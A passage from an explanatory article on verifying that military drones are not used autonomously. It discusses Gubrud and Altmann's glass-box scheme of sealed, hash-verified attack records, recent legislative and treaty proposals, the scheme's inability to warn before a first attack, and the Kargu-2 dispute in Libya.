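Records and forensics would work better together. Under Altmann's scheme, a suspiciously fast reaction or an implausible number of drones would be grounds for requesting the record of that attack. He also proposes collecting witness statements and searching the internet for signs of violations. An army could then clear itself by producing a valid record, without letting anyone examine its drones' software.

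### Still no prototype

Nobody appears to have published a prototype or trial of the glass-box scheme. Gubrud's diagram of it went before the UN's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters in 2014. Ten years later, Altmann still listed development and testing as future work, along with a systematic study of how states might cheat. He recommended starting with simulations, then testing hardware with the help of governments, as Britain and Norway did for nuclear verification.

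The scheme's basic components already exist. Altmann says armed forces routinely record remotely controlled attacks, and hash software is widely used. States could try the scheme before agreeing on a treaty. They would give their hashes to a mutually trusted intermediary, who could later confirm that a published recording was authentic.

Recent official proposals would have armies keep records but would not give outsiders a way to check them. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require records of targeting data, decision logic and operators' actions that are good enough for a review after an attack, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". REAIM, a series of international conferences on military AI, also recommends that armed forces document decisions when they use automated weapons, according to heise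 online's *Artificial Intelligence*.

A draft of the Geneva text discussed in August 2026 called for autonomous weapons to be traceable and explainable (ICRC, 2026). An army could meet that requirement with records that only its own investigators saw. Still, these proposals would create much of the material that the glass-box scheme needs, and adding an outside hash would be a smaller step than building the whole system from scratch.

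### Breakout and the first attack

The scheme records attacks, so it can give no warning before the first one. If the invented force of 2,000 drones has a dormant mode, it can become autonomous in an hour and attack the same night without creating any suspicious records beforehand. Frequent downloads could reveal missing identifiers the next morning, long before anyone asked for the videos, which might help other states prepare for a second night of attacks.

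Gubrud argued in 2014 that the ability to verify suspected cases "should be a sufficient deterrent". His argument is more convincing for a state that would have to cheat repeatedly. If each autonomous campaign had an independent 30% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure over five campaigns would be 83%. A state that expected to win the war on the first night would have much less reason to worry about an investigation several months later.

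Gubrud and Altmann were more cautious in their 2013 paper. They thought their measures, combined with inspections and other safeguards, would be enough for weapons aimed at people and at nonstrategic military targets, but expected that states might need stronger measures for weapons of strategic concern. A force that could destroy a country's air defences in one night would presumably be of strategic concern.

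Records would be more useful for settling accusations. After the UN panel's report on Libya, STM and the Turkish government denied that the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously, but they offered no records that outsiders could check. Whoever operated the drones could have used sealed records to show an operator's order for each disputed attack. Without them, the dispute still depends on a few sentences in the panel's report and the manufacturer's word.
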